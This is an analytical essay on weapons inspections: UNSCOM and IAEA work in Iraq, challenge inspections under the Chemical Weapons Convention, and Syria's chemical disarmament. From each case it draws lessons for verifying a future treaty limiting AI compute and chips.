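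The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that Iraq's deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz, said Kay wanted the documents "for CIA purposes". About 30 of the 44 inspectors were American, but the Security Council rejected the accusation. Iraq gave way and let the team leave with the papers, as Stars and Stripes' *Iraq agrees to free observers* (1991) had reported it would. On its next mission the IAEA confirmed that Iraq had done calculations and experiments for a basic nuclear weapon but did not yet have a working design. Inspectors later had the main buildings of the Al-Atheer weapons research centre destroyed.

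The inspectors won the standoff in the car park because the Security Council backed them and Iraq had reason to fear more bombing. Their legal right to the documents would have helped them much less without that support, as they found a few years later.

Inspectors also monitored Iraq's imports. In 1996 the Security Council required both Iraq and the exporting country to notify them of any sale of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and weapons uses. Inspectors could then visit the item where Iraq was using it, tag it and add it to their monitoring plan. They assumed any undeclared import was for weapons and could destroy it. A scheme to track AI chips would work in much the same way and face the same smuggling problem. Firms in Syria, Jordan and several other countries helped Iraq obtain banned goods, even though the Council's rules bound every state.

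### What they destroyed and what they missed

By March 1998, according to UNSCOM (1998), its inspectors had supervised the destruction of the following:

| Programme | Main items destroyed |
|---|---|
| Missiles | 48 operational long-range missiles, 6 mobile launchers, 28 operational fixed launch pads, 30 chemical warheads |
| Chemical weapons | 38,537 filled and empty munitions, 690 tonnes of agent, more than 3,000 tonnes of ingredients, 426 pieces of production equipment |
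| Biological weapons | The main production plant at Al-Hakam and equipment from other sites |

Koch and colleagues credit UNSCOM with overseeing the destruction of 817 of Iraq's 819 Scud missiles, but 817 is the number UNSCOM could account for, and Iraq had fired most of those in its wars. About 100 experts from 23 countries spent two years disposing of the declared chemical weapons, according to *Nearly half a million liters of chemical warfare agents destroyed*. The IAEA removed all the weapons-usable nuclear material it knew of.

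These figures probably understate what the inspections achieved. Mahdi Obeidi, who ran Iraq's centrifuge research, recalled that President Saddam Hussein ordered the enrichment work to resume straight after the war. Saddam changed course once the Council threatened renewed force and inspectors were on their way. *Sanctions with Inspectors*, a book chapter based partly on captured Iraqi records, says he then had officials destroy many undeclared weapons, along with the paperwork. UNSCOM did not supervise that destruction, but Saddam probably would not have ordered it without the threat of inspection.

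UNSCOM acknowledged in its *Letter dated 27 January 1999* (1999) that Iraq had "very substantially misled" it for its first four years. It had to revise favourable conclusions it had already reported to the Security Council, most of which it had reached by taking Iraq's declarations at face value.

Inspectors exposed part of the deception by accounting for Iraq's imports of growth medium, the nutrient in which laboratories culture bacteria. Iraq had imported far more than its hospitals could need and could not explain what had happened to about 17 tonnes of it. In July 1995 Iraq admitted running a biological weapons programme but denied putting the agents into weapons.

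On 7 August 1995, Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Iraqi officials did not know how much he would reveal, so they rushed to make their own disclosures first and blamed him for the earlier lies. They packed documents, microfiches and videotapes into boxes, drove them to Kamel's chicken farm, and hinted to the inspectors to look there.

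The inspectors now learned that Iraq had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents before the Gulf War, and that after invading Kuwait it had begun a crash programme to build a nuclear bomb from reactor fuel under IAEA safeguards. Iraq's chemical declaration of March 1995 had left out whole types of agent, production methods and sites, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Kamel told his UN interviewers that Iraq had since destroyed the weapons themselves, which was largely true. Few people outside government knew he had said so until a transcript leaked in early 2003.

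Most of what the inspectors had missed was therefore the history of programmes that Iraq had already ended. Al-Hakam was an exception. Inspectors had visited the plant, which Iraq passed off as a maker of animal feed, and it was still standing when its real purpose became known. They had it demolished in 1996.

### The collapse of 1998

By the mid-1990s the Security Council's permanent members no longer agreed on what Iraq had to do. France and Russia wanted to ease sanctions in steps to reward partial compliance, while the United States and Britain insisted on complete disarmament first. Iraq reportedly encouraged the split with bribes and business deals. In November 1993 Iraq accepted long-term monitoring, which it had resisted for two years, hoping for quick sanctions relief in return, but it got none. In autumn 1994 Saddam moved troops towards Kuwait to pressure the Council into easing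 sanctions, then backed down.

The United States also weakened the central bargain of Resolution 687. In March 1997 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright said the United States did not agree that sanctions should end if Iraq met its obligations on weapons of mass destruction. In October 1998 Congress made it American policy to support Saddam's removal. Iraqi leaders followed these statements closely. *Sanctions with Inspectors* reports that Saddam told his advisers more than once that Iraq could have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them.

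After Kamel's defection, UNSCOM started investigating how Iraq hid things as well as what it hid. The search led to palaces, military bases and the security services, because the units that had moved documents also protected Saddam. Iraq saw the new inspections as a cover for overthrowing him. The Washington Institute, an American think tank, describes growing unease among some permanent members of the Security Council about UNSCOM's tough approach and the risk that it would lead to American military action.

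Spying made the dispute worse. UNSCOM had no satellites or agents of its own, so it needed help from governments that did. In his September 1991 diary, the missile inspector noted that the people briefing his team for the UN were mostly American, and he declined to guess who employed them. From 1996, UNSCOM itself intercepted Iraqi radio traffic to learn how officials were hiding evidence. In early 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had hidden eavesdropping equipment in UNSCOM's remote monitoring system and used it to listen to the Iraqi military without UNSCOM's leaders knowing.

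Iraq had long made such accusations and had used them in October 1997 to expel most of the American inspectors. The later reports do not excuse Iraq's false declarations, which began before UNSCOM's first inspection, but they did give other governments a good reason to distrust the inspectorate. AI inspectors would need intelligence too, since a secret data centre is hard to find without it. Their rules would have to let governments pass them tips but not use the inspections to spy, which may be difficult when the inspected computers hold commercial and military secrets.

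In February 1998, UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan negotiated a compromise that restarted inspections. Iraq stopped cooperating in August but gave in on 14 November, when American and British strikes were imminent, and the inspectors returned three days later. On 15 December UNSCOM's chairman, the Australian diplomat Richard Butler, reported that new Iraqi restrictions had prevented any progress. The IAEA's report of the same week was much more positive, describing Iraq's cooperation as sufficient for efficient work.

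The UN began withdrawing the inspectors that night, ahead of Operation Desert Fox, a 70-hour bombing campaign that the United States and Britain started the next day. *Sanctions with Inspectors* wrongly describes Iraq as having kicked the inspectors out. The bombing seriously damaged Iraq's missile programme, but it also ended inspections for almost four years, because Iraq refused to let anyone back in except for a yearly IAEA check on stored uranium. Koch and colleagues, who generally favour military pressure, judge the operation counterproductive.

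In December 1999 the Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). UNMOVIC employed its inspectors directly instead of borrowing them from governments, partly to prevent more spying. The Council also offered to suspend sanctions if Iraq cooperated. Eleven members voted for the resolution, but China, France, Russia and Malaysia abstained. Iraq had little reason to give in to a divided Council.

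### The return of inspectors and the invasion

Inspectors got back into Iraq only when the United States prepared to invade. On 16 September 2002, with American forces gathering in the region, Iraq said it would readmit inspectors. On 8 November the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1441, which found Iraq in "material breach" of its obligations, gave it a final opportunity to comply and warned of "serious consequences". Inspections resumed on 27 November, and Iraq soon handed over a declaration of about 12,000 pages.

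UNMOVIC carried out roughly 700 inspections in less than four months. It found some undeclared chemical rockets and discovered that Iraq's new Al-Samoud 2 missile could exceed the range limit by about 30 kilometres. Iraq agreed to give up the missiles, and inspectors had overseen the destruction of about 65 of them when the war cut their work short, according to the Project on Defense Alternatives, an American research group. Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's Director General, told the Council in February 2003 that his inspectors had found no evidence of banned nuclear activity.

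UNMOVIC's chairman, Hans Blix, was more guarded. He listed unanswered questions about anthrax, the nerve agent VX and missing chemical bombs, and in early March he said the main disarmament tasks would take months to resolve. The United States and Britain could not win enough support for a second resolution authorising force. The inspectors left on 18 March, and the invasion began two days later.

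Resolution 687 made the ceasefire depend on Iraq's acceptance of its terms but did not specify who could declare the ceasefire over. The American and British governments argued that Iraq's breach of the resolution ended the ceasefire and revived the Council's 1990 authorisation to use force. Many other governments and international lawyers thought only the Council could decide that. When a treaty leaves this point open, its strongest members are more likely to act alone.

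After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, a large American-led team, searched the country and questioned its scientists. It concluded in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme and destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991, and appeared to have destroyed its biological weapons too. Troops later found several thousand old chemical munitions, most from before 1991 and badly decayed, but no active programme. The group also concluded that Saddam had wanted to rebuild his weapons once sanctions ended. Inspection and sanctions had therefore kept Iraq disarmed without changing his ambitions, and lifting sanctions and withdrawing the monitors at the same time would have been a real risk.

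### Why Iraq could not prove it had complied

Iraq had destroyed much of the evidence that could have shown it had disarmed. In the summer of 1991 its officials secretly blew up or buried weapons that the Council had ordered them to destroy under supervision. They did not tell UNSCOM until March 1992, and even then they moved wreckage between sites and planted pieces to fit their story. The inspectors had to dig up fragments, count them and send samples to laboratories.

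The inspectors' findings often contradicted Iraq's account. Iraq denied that it had ever put VX in weapons, but laboratories found VX breakdown products on fragments of buried warheads. Iraq also claimed to have lost 550 artillery shells filled with mustard agent and said the contents would have decayed anyway. Inspectors then recovered a dozen such shells at an old depot, and the mustard inside was still 94–97% pure. In July 1998 an inspector found a document indicating that Iraq had dropped about 6,000 fewer chemical bombs in the 1980s than it had declared. Iraqi officials took the document from her and would not return it.

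The discrepancies were fair reasons for suspicion, but together they did not amount to a hidden arsenal. Searches that found nothing could not settle the matter either, because an empty site shows only that no weapons are there, and inspectors could not search the whole country. In 1993 an UNSCOM team spent a month visiting more than 30 sites, using ground-penetrating radar mounted on helicopters, and found no banned missiles. An earlier IAEA team had found no trace of a reported underground reactor.

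In August 1998 Iraq demanded that UNSCOM either prove that Iraq still had banned weapons or declare it disarmed. UNSCOM replied that Iraq had to prove its case, because Iraq controlled the information. That was a sensible rule for a government that had lied so often, and the alternative would have rewarded good concealment. But if Iraq had really burned the records, it could not satisfy the inspectors, who had no way to tell whether the records had been burned.

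Captured records help explain why Iraq didn't tell the whole truth once it had nothing left to hide. *Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) argues that revealing more about past weapons would have confirmed that Iraq's leaders had been lying and made sanctions relief less likely, while continued denial would also have kept sanctions in place. The state's internal weaknesses made the problem worse, because officials struggled to coordinate their disclosures and subordinates feared that admitting something new would anger Saddam even when he had authorised it.

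The aftermath of Kamel's defection fits this account. The CIA later concluded that Iraq had genuinely tried to come clean in 1995 and had ended its major concealment operations. At the time, however, Iraq's most honest disclosures did the most damage to its case, because the new documents convinced foreign governments that it was a skilled deceiver that told the truth only when caught.

*Sanctions with Inspectors* puts more of the blame on the governments applying the pressure. Threats work only if the target believes that compliance will end the punishment, and Iraqi leaders increasingly doubted that it would. In a recorded meeting in August 1991, Saddam was already complaining that he had given up his weapons and received nothing in return. Koch and colleagues instead stress that military threats became less credible after most coalition forces went home. There is evidence for both views.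 Iraq made its largest concessions when it feared attack, in 1991 and again in 2002, but in 1998 it stopped cooperating even though Saddam expected to be bombed. Fear of attack could make Iraq admit inspectors, but continued cooperation also required some hope of relief.

Another common explanation is that Saddam wanted Iran to think he still had chemical weapons. Koch and colleagues take this seriously, and Saddam told an American interrogator after his capture that he had worried about revealing Iraq's weakness to Iran. *Sanctions with Inspectors* finds no new evidence for this explanation in the records. Concern about Iran may have influenced how he spoke in public, but it does less to explain why his officials spent years privately discussing how to get the inspectors to close their files.

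An AI treaty could create a worse version of the same problem. If a government secretly trained a model above the compute limit, then deleted it for fear of being caught, inspectors would have no fragments to dig up, and a single surviving copy would be enough to restore the model. The treaty should therefore require states to destroy illegal models under supervision and preserve the training records. It could also give states that have cheated some reason to confess early by offering them reduced penalties.

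An AI treaty should also define what counts as enough compliance. In June 1998 UNSCOM listed a few priority issues, focusing on missing weapons and setting aside matters such as past research. But it warned that resolving all of them would still not amount to a full accounting, and by then the Security Council was too divided to agree on an end point. The United States and its allies might have done better to accept some uncertainty about Iraq's past in return for strict monitoring of its future. That would have required them to ease sanctions on a government they wanted to remove.

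### The human cost of sanctions

Iraqi civilians suffered much of the harm from the embargo. Iraq had imported about 70% of its food, and wartime bombing had badly damaged its water, power and sewage systems. *Causes and differentials of childhood mortality in Iraq* cites an estimate by the Iraqi health ministry that funds for health care fell by 90% during the 1990s.

In 1991 the Council offered to let Iraq sell some oil to pay for food and medicine, but Saddam rejected the conditions. The Council approved a larger scheme, the Oil-for-Food Programme, in April 1995, and after long negotiations Iraq started exporting under it in December 1996. The governments that maintained the embargo and Saddam, who delayed relief from it, share responsibility for the suffering between 1991 and 1996.

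For years the best-known measure of that suffering was a figure of half a million dead children, which came from a 1999 survey by UNICEF, the UN children's agency. In central and southern Iraq, where Saddam's government supplied the interviewers, the survey indicated that deaths before the age of five had risen from 56 per 1,000 births in the late 1980s to 131 in the late 1990s. UNICEF's director said there would have been 500,000 fewer child deaths from 1991 to 1998 if child mortality had kept falling as it did in the 1980s. Many people took this as a count of children killed by sanctions.

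Later surveys contradicted the 1999 results on child mortality. Dyson and Cetorelli (2017), in *Changing views on child mortality and economic sanctions in Iraq*, compared those results with three large household surveys from 2004, 2006 and 2011, in which interviewers asked women about all the children they had borne. All three put child mortality in the late 1990s at around 40 per 1,000, and none showed a large rise after 1990. Dyson and Cetorelli conclude that the Iraqi government rigged the 1999 data to turn world opinion against sanctions.

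Dyson had earlier argued in *Child mortality in Iraq since 1990* (2006) that mortality rose sharply after the war. *The boundless attempts to conceal and justify the brutal Sanctions Regime*, by the Geneva human rights group GICJ, rejects the correction. Surveys of this kind can miss deaths because mothers may leave out children who died long ago. The organisers of the 2004 survey suspected this and re-interviewed every household. But all three surveys would have had to miss most of the deaths to hide a rise as large as UNICEF reported, so the correction is convincing.

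Even with this correction, sanctions may still have done serious harm. The surveys measured whether children survived, so they would miss the lasting damage that hunger, illness and poor schooling could do to survivors. Child mortality also fell much more slowly in Iraq than in neighbouring countries from the early 1980s onwards, although Dyson and Cetorelli attribute most of that difference to Saddam's wars and misrule.

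The false figure strengthened the campaign against sanctions in the late 1990s, and in 2010 the former British prime minister Tony Blair cited a similar one to defend the invasion. Saddam's government had a reason to exaggerate the harm caused by broad sanctions, and it controlled much of the evidence. The Security Council has since tended to choose narrower measures, such as asset freezes and bans on particular goods, although its sanctions on North Korea later became broad.

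## Challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention

Iraq admitted UNSCOM because it had lost a war, but the negotiators of the CWC, which took effect in April 1997, wanted inspectors to have similar access in countries at peace. Each party gives up in advance the right to refuse a challenge inspection at any site, whether declared or secret, military or commercial. Trapp (2019), in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, counts more than 7,000 on-site inspections by the OPCW in the treaty's first 22 years. None was a challenge inspection, and no state appears to have requested one since.

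### From request to report

The Chemical Weapons Convention sets out the procedure in *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* and most of the deadlines in *Part X. Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*. The requesting state writes to the OPCW's Executive Council and its Director-General at the same time. It specifies the suspect state, the airport or other point of entry, the size and type of the site, the rules it thinks the state has broken and the information behind its suspicion. The treaty sets no standard of proof for this information. The requesting state can withhold the site's exact location until shortly before the inspectors travel.

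The Council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty's scope. (An annex to Trapp's paper gives 24 hours, but the treaty says 12.) Stopping it takes three-quarters of all 41 members, or 31 votes, and neither the requesting nor the suspect state can take part. Members who are absent or barred from voting in effect support the inspection, as Tucker (2002) points out in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, the record of a workshop of 28 experts. OPCW inspectors go unless the Council votes to stop them, whereas the IAEA's Board has to vote before it can demand access.

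The Director-General picks an inspection team that includes no nationals of the requesting state or the suspect state. The suspect state learns the location at least 12 hours before the team lands, and the remaining deadlines are counted from the landing.

| Deadline | What has to happen by then |
|---|---|
| 12 hours after landing | The inspected state starts recording the vehicles that leave the site |
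| 24 hours | The two sides agree on a perimeter, or the inspected state proposes its own |
| 36 hours | The team reaches the perimeter and starts watching the exits |
| 108 hours | The team gets inside |
| 84 hours after getting inside | The inspection ends, unless the inspected state agrees to extend it |
| 72 hours after returning to base | The team submits a preliminary report |
| 20 days after the inspection | The inspected state receives a draft of the final report |
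| 30 days after the inspection | The Director-General receives the final report |

The gap between 36 and 108 hours exists mainly to allow for disputes about the perimeter. The inspected state can propose an alternative to the requesting state's perimeter, and if the two sides still disagree after 72 hours at the site, the alternative stands. Part X requires the alternative to enclose the whole requested area, which rules out the much narrower perimeter that Greengarden (2020), in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, expects a hostile government to offer. A wider perimeter can still help a state that is cheating, because it keeps inspectors further from the buildings that matter while they wait and leaves more places to hide whatever came out of them.

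While they wait for access, the inspectors can photograph traffic, check departing vehicles and take air, soil and wipe samples in a strip up to 50 metres wide outside the perimeter. They can't search people or private cars. In one trial at a chemical plant, the shift changed during the inspection and dozens of vehicles left at once, so the team concentrated on tankers and trucks carrying drums. Before the team reaches the site, the inspected state monitors its own exits. Tucker reports that the OPCW considered this monitoring worthless as evidence.

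Together, the 12 hours' notice and the 108 hours give a cheating state up to five days to prepare. In that time it could probably empty a storeroom but not remove every trace of a production line. Chemical plants already declared to the OPCW get much less time, because the team must reach the perimeter within 24 hours of landing and go in after a briefing of no more than three hours.

The Council reviews the final report and considers whether the state broke the treaty and whether the requesting state abused its right. Either conclusion needs the votes of two-thirds of all members, or 28 of 41. Blocking an inspection takes 31 votes, so 11 members can let one go ahead by not voting against it, while 14 can prevent a non-compliance finding by withholding their support. If the Council finds abuse, it considers whether the requesting state should pay some of the costs.

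### Managed access

Managed access lets an inspected state protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons while inspectors still check for violations. Suppose a company is testing a new manufacturing process in a pilot plant, and inspectors want to know whether the plant is making nerve agent. In Tucker's example, the rest of the team waits at the door while one inspector walks through to check for banned equipment or activity. Only that inspector, who has a duty of confidentiality, sees the company's process.

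The state can also remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and restrict chemical analysis to substances on the treaty's lists. OPCW laboratory software has five levels for hiding results, and the strictest gives only a yes or no. The chemist then can't tell an exact match from a partial one, or whether the machine is working. The software also doesn't report chemicals that aren't on the lists, so it would miss a new agent.

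Another method is random selection, in which inspectors choose a few buildings or rooms at random. This works well for a row of identical storage bunkers, because a cheat can't predict which ones the inspectors will open, but badly in a laboratory where only one room out of 15 may matter. Several of Tucker's experts thought inspectors should first walk through such a building with all the doors open and then pick rooms to examine closely.

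Under the Convention's managed access rules, an inspected state may limit what inspectors see, but it may not use those rules to conceal a breach. It must make every reasonable effort to show that anything it withholds is unrelated to the suspected violation. If the two sides can't agree on access, the state can keep the disputed area closed, and the inspectors can only describe the refusal in their report. Any penalty then depends on whether members of the Executive Council treat the refusal as evidence of a violation.

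Challenge inspections developed as an idea in the last years of the negotiations. In 1984 the United States proposed short-notice inspections that no country could refuse. The Soviet Union unexpectedly accepted the principle in 1987, so Western governments had to think harder about what foreign inspectors might see at their own secret sites. British officials held trial inspections at some of Britain's secret sites and concluded that they could allow at least some access to any building.

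Chemical companies had a similar worry about trade secrets, which managed access largely addressed. They also supported the treaty because they wanted to distance themselves from chemical weapons and because the CWC restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that stay outside it. The main American industry association estimated that US firms could lose about $600 million a year in sales if the United States did not join. Managed access probably made the inspections tolerable to companies that already had a commercial interest in the treaty.

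AI companies also have trade secrets to protect, but these rules would need rewriting for data centres because they let the inspected state log off computers and cover equipment. Chemical inspectors can do without the computers in a factory office, but inspectors looking for an illegal training run would need to examine the computers, and a state could use the current rules to hide the evidence.

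### What the practice inspections showed

By 2002 Brazil, India, Pakistan, South Africa, Sweden, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States had held trial challenge inspections. The trials used teams of roughly ten people, although a large military or chemical site might need three times as many. Language was a problem in Brazil, where several inspectors spoke Spanish but none spoke Portuguese, and they understood about three-quarters of what they heard. At American military sites, the hosts tended to make their opening briefing as uninformative as possible.

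A British trial tested what happens when the requesting state sends an observer, as the treaty allows. The person playing the observer had instructions to collect intelligence, so the hosts confined the observer to a small room. The observer then called a press conference and accused the hosts of hiding essential information. British officials also found that inspectors became suspicious when hosts were too helpful, because the inspectors felt they were being steered.

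Tucker's workshop discussed a fictional inspection of a 700-acre chemical complex. In the script, the 30 inspectors arrived on four flights over two days because the airlines had so few free seats. The host state used the full 108 hours, sent the factory's workers home, limited the team to five laboratory rooms and refused to let it sample some suspicious drums. The team found no banned chemicals but could not resolve its doubts. The host then called the inspection request abusive and demanded compensation. Each of the host's moves in the script was either legal or hard to prove illegal.

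Sampling is slow even with a cooperative host. The OPCW estimated that a team could collect and analyse five to seven samples on site in 84 hours. Perimeter talks are also likely to cause delay. Greengarden cites a 2011 exercise in which the OPCW treated an uncooperative host as the most probable case, since even an innocent government is likely to take offence.

The trials suggest that the OPCW could meet the timetable with a small team. They can't show how a government hiding a real weapon would behave, because every host had volunteered.

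### Why no state has asked

The United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating the CWC in the treaty's first five years. Iran denied it, and Washington never requested a challenge inspection, although John Bolton, then the senior State Department official for arms control, called such inspections a "flexible and indispensable tool" in January 2002. In 2018 the United States accused Iran again, of failing to declare chemical munitions it had sent to Libya in the 1980s and of developing incapacitating drugs for use as weapons. Iran would have needed the votes of 31 Council members to block a request, so the voting rule was not the obstacle.

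The United States may plausibly have held back from requesting inspections because it feared that they would find nothing. Tucker's experts thought that a guilty state would almost certainly keep inspectors out of a building full of chemical shells, because refusing would do it less harm than being caught. At best, they expected an inspection to reveal a suspicious pattern. If inspectors found nothing, Iran could have presented the result as proof of innocence, and another empty site would have been especially embarrassing for the United States after the failure to find weapons in Iraq. An inspection was also a poor way to settle the Libyan accusation, which concerned a shipment decades earlier.

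Intelligence agencies also have reason to be cautious, because requesting a challenge inspection could expose what they know. The requesting state does not have to reveal its sources, and its observer can brief the inspectors in private. But the inspectors need precise information to know where to look, and Tucker warns that anything given to the Council is likely to leak. This concern fits the early accusations against Iran, which relied on American intelligence. It explains less of the reluctance to request inspections when the evidence is already public or a government is willing to reveal what it knows. In 2018, for example, the United States, Britain and France bombed three suspected chemical weapons sites in Syria, which showed the Syrian government that they had identified those sites.

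Iran could also have retaliated by asking to inspect an American base. The United States has shown that it would not welcome such a visit. A 1998 American law lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security, although the treaty gives no such right. The Defense Department also considered the full 108-hour delay an absolute right, which other experts disputed. Retaliation is a serious concern for the major military powers, which are also the countries most likely to have the intelligence to support a request. But fear of retaliation doesn't explain why well over a hundred states with few military secrets have never requested an inspection, though most of them would struggle to find a suspicious site by themselves.

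The treaty also offers steps short of an inspection. One party can ask another to explain itself and should get an answer within ten days. It can also put the question through the Executive Council, and if the answer doesn't settle the matter within 60 days, it can request a special session of all the parties. According to Tucker, many governments would regard an inspection request without such talks as an insult. China, Iran and Russia have argued that a state must exhaust consultation first. The European Union disagrees, and the treaty's text supports the EU's position. Under Article IX, states "should, whenever possible" try to resolve doubts first, "without prejudice" to their right to an inspection. Greengarden adds that the negotiators deliberately replaced a stricter "shall" with "should".

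Consultation has settled many smaller problems, such as missing declarations, but it also alerts violators, who can then remove evidence. Nor does it settle what happens when a state's answers are inadequate. In October 2021, 45 states asked Russia about the nerve-agent poisoning of the opposition politician Alexei Navalny. Russia responded with its own questions, and none of the 45 then requested an inspection.

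Fear of the political consequences probably explains most of states' remaining reluctance to request challenge inspections. Trapp, a chemist who advised the treaty's negotiators and later worked at the OPCW, writes that states feared both excessive political risk and the damage a failed inspection could do to the mechanism. Requesting an inspection has also become politically harder the longer the mechanism has gone unused. Tucker's experts thought one or two challenge inspections a year would be healthy, and if states had started that way in 1997, a request might now seem almost routine. By 2002 the first one was already certain to be a major diplomatic event, and the requesting state would have to justify being the first to use the mechanism as well as its suspicion.

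### Sudan in 2025 and 2026

States have a recent reason to request a challenge inspection in Sudan. In May 2025 the United States announced it had concluded that Sudan's government used chemical weapons in 2024. The Washington Post later reported that videos, documents and text messages it had obtained indicated that Sudanese authorities had secretly stockpiled chlorine weapons, tested chlorine bombs and drawn up a list of targets. Tucker had noted that published evidence makes a request easier, because the requesting state doesn't have to expose its own sources.

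States have so far chosen consultation. On 23 November 2026 the OPCW's Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, said that some parties had sought clarification from Sudan under Article IX and that the OPCW had offered technical help to look into the reports (Sputnik's *禁止化学武器组织提议协助苏丹调查化武相关报道* (2026)). She also asked governments to share any relevant information. Sudan had said in July that it was ready to cooperate with the OPCW and that its national committee was never meant to replace the treaty's procedures (Asharq Al-Awsat's *Sudan Opens Door to Int'l Probe into Chemical Weapons Allegations* (2026)). At the November conference it again pointed to the committee's work (allAfrica's *Sudan Participates in 31st Conference of States Parties to Chemical Weapons Convention* (2026)).

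Sudan sits on the Executive Council that is examining the allegations. It will lose its seat in May 2027, according to allAfrica's *Diplomatic Setback At the Hague Fuels Pressure On Sudan Over Chemical Weapons* (2026). If another state requested a challenge inspection of Sudan before then, Sudan could not vote on whether to block it.

Russia, which accuses Ukraine of using toxic chemicals, expects OPCW experts to visit in 2027 (Fenin (2026), in *Следствие везли*). This visit is hardly a challenge inspection, since a government can announce it months ahead.

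Chlorine's civilian uses may partly explain the restraint over Sudan. Factories and waterworks use it routinely, and owning it breaks the treaty only if the owner means to use it as a weapon. Inspectors who found a warehouse full of chlorine cylinders would still have to establish what they were for, as would inspectors who found a warehouse full of AI chips.

### Deterrent or dead letter

Defenders of the right can argue that it deters violations even when no state uses it. A government planning a secret chemical weapons plant has to assume that inspectors could arrive within days and that its allies couldn't block them without 31 votes. It may decide not to build the plant, or to keep its programme small and easy to move. Either choice would be a success for the treaty, but outsiders would see little evidence of it.

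The opposing view is that governments no longer believe anyone will request a challenge inspection. The Arms Control Association (2021) urged states to "establish a precedent for challenge inspections", which suggests that it saw little value in an untested right. Syria is the clearest evidence. Its government joined the treaty in 2013 but kept rockets and other munitions that inspectors found only in 2026, after that government fell (Global Issues, *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria*, 2026). Any other treaty member could have requested an inspection in those years. The right did not deter Syria from hiding weapons, although it may have deterred other governments whose plans never became known.

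Records from inside a cheating government would be the best evidence for deciding between these views, as captured files were in Iraq. The inspectors in Syria also found extensive documentation. If it shows that officials moved stocks or dropped projects because they feared a challenge inspection, the right to request one had some deterrent effect even there. The case for deterrence would be much weaker if officials planned around routine inspections and air strikes but never mentioned challenge inspections.

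A credible threat to request an inspection would be another test. If several governments told Sudan privately that they would make a request within weeks, and Sudan then opened the suspected sites, that would be evidence that the right still has some power. If Sudan ignored them, they could make the request and find out whether the OPCW can field a full team on time and whether Sudan lets it in. Money may now be an obstacle too, since Koblentz (2026) reports in *Chemical Security Is National Security* that the United States has stopped funding work to find and destroy chemical weapons.

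On present evidence, the right to request a challenge inspection has lost force through disuse more than it has deterred violations. Governments have made many serious accusations since 1997, so the lack of requests does not mean that there was nothing to inspect. States could still revive the right, since the legal power is intact and the voting rule favours the requesting state. A new treaty could avoid the problem by requiring a few short-notice inspections every year, chosen partly by lot, so that an inspection would not amount to an accusation and inspectors would get regular practice.

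## Syria's chemical weapons: the measures used in place of a challenge inspection

Other governments did not request a challenge inspection in Syria, although they had stronger grounds for one there than they have had anywhere else. They relied first on a disarmament deal backed by the Security Council, then on investigations that the OPCW had to improvise, and finally on penalties that its members adopted by majority vote.

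### The removal deal of 2013

On 21 August 2013, during Syria's civil war, rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, a rebel-held area outside Damascus. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Damascus 'Rejects' Watchdog Vote Curbing Chemical Exports to Syria* puts the dead at more than 1,400, though some counts are much lower. Syria had never joined the CWC, so nobody had a treaty right to inspect it. US President Barack Obama threatened air strikes against the government of Bashar al-Assad. Russia, Assad's main ally, proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons instead. American and Russian diplomats agreed on a plan in Geneva on 14 September, and Syria joined the treaty the same day.

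The plan became binding on 27 September. The OPCW's Executive Council set the deadlines and told inspectors to visit any site that a CWC member linked to the weapons programme, unless the Director-General thought the visit unwarranted. The Security Council then unanimously adopted Resolution 2118, which obliged Syria to follow the OPCW's decision and give inspectors immediate access to any site. The resolution also authorised other countries to remove the chemicals, which the CWC normally forbids.

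The resolution threatened measures under Chapter VII if Syria broke its terms or if anyone in Syria used chemical weapons. But the Security Council would have to adopt another resolution to impose them, and Russia could veto it.

Syria disabled its declared production equipment by the deadline of 1 November 2013. It then missed two deadlines for shipping out the chemicals, and by early February 2014, when nearly all of them should have gone, less than 5% had left. Syria blamed the fighting. After more pressure from abroad it accepted a new schedule, and the last of about 1,300 tonnes left the port of Latakia on 23 June. An American ship neutralised about 600 tonnes at sea, and plants in several countries destroyed the rest. OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) confirms that all the declared chemicals shipped out of Syria and all 27 declared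 production facilities have been destroyed.

### Why Syria gave up so much

Fear of an American attack started the process. An attack was far from certain, since the British parliament had voted against joining the strikes and the US Congress looked likely to refuse its approval. But Assad evidently thought the risk serious enough to admit to an arsenal his government had never formally acknowledged. He could also fight the war with conventional weapons, so his chemical weapons were easier to give up than his air force would have been.

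Russia's role mattered as much. According to Arab News, Syria agreed to disarm under both Russian and American pressure. Assad could hardly ignore Russia's advice, because Russia supplied him with arms and protected him at the UN. Russia had also put its reputation behind the plan. Under an AI treaty, the United States or China could put the same kind of pressure on a smaller country that relies on it for chips, but neither has a patron that could pressure it in turn.

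The timetable helped because it made delay obvious. When Syria fell behind in early 2014, other governments could compare the tonnage shipped with the tonnage due without having to argue about Syria's intentions. But the timetable covered only what Syria had declared.

### What Syria kept

OPCW experts soon found gaps in Syria's declaration. They have raised 26 issues since 2014, many involving large quantities of agents or munitions that Syria may not have declared. They had settled only seven of these issues by May 2026.

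Reports of chlorine attacks began in the spring of 2014, while ships were still collecting the declared chemicals. The treaty has a procedure for investigating alleged use, but *The CWC at 25* notes that no member requested that either. The OPCW's Director-General, Ahmet Üzümcü, instead used his general mandate to set up one team to examine Syria's declaration and another, the Fact-Finding Mission, to examine the reported attacks. The mission could establish whether chemical weapons had been used, but not who had used them.

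In 2015 the Security Council, with Russia's support, filled that gap with a joint UN-OPCW investigation. The investigators blamed the Syrian government for several attacks and the Islamic State group for others. In February 2017 Western governments proposed sanctions on Syria to carry out the threat in Resolution 2118, but Russia and China vetoed them.

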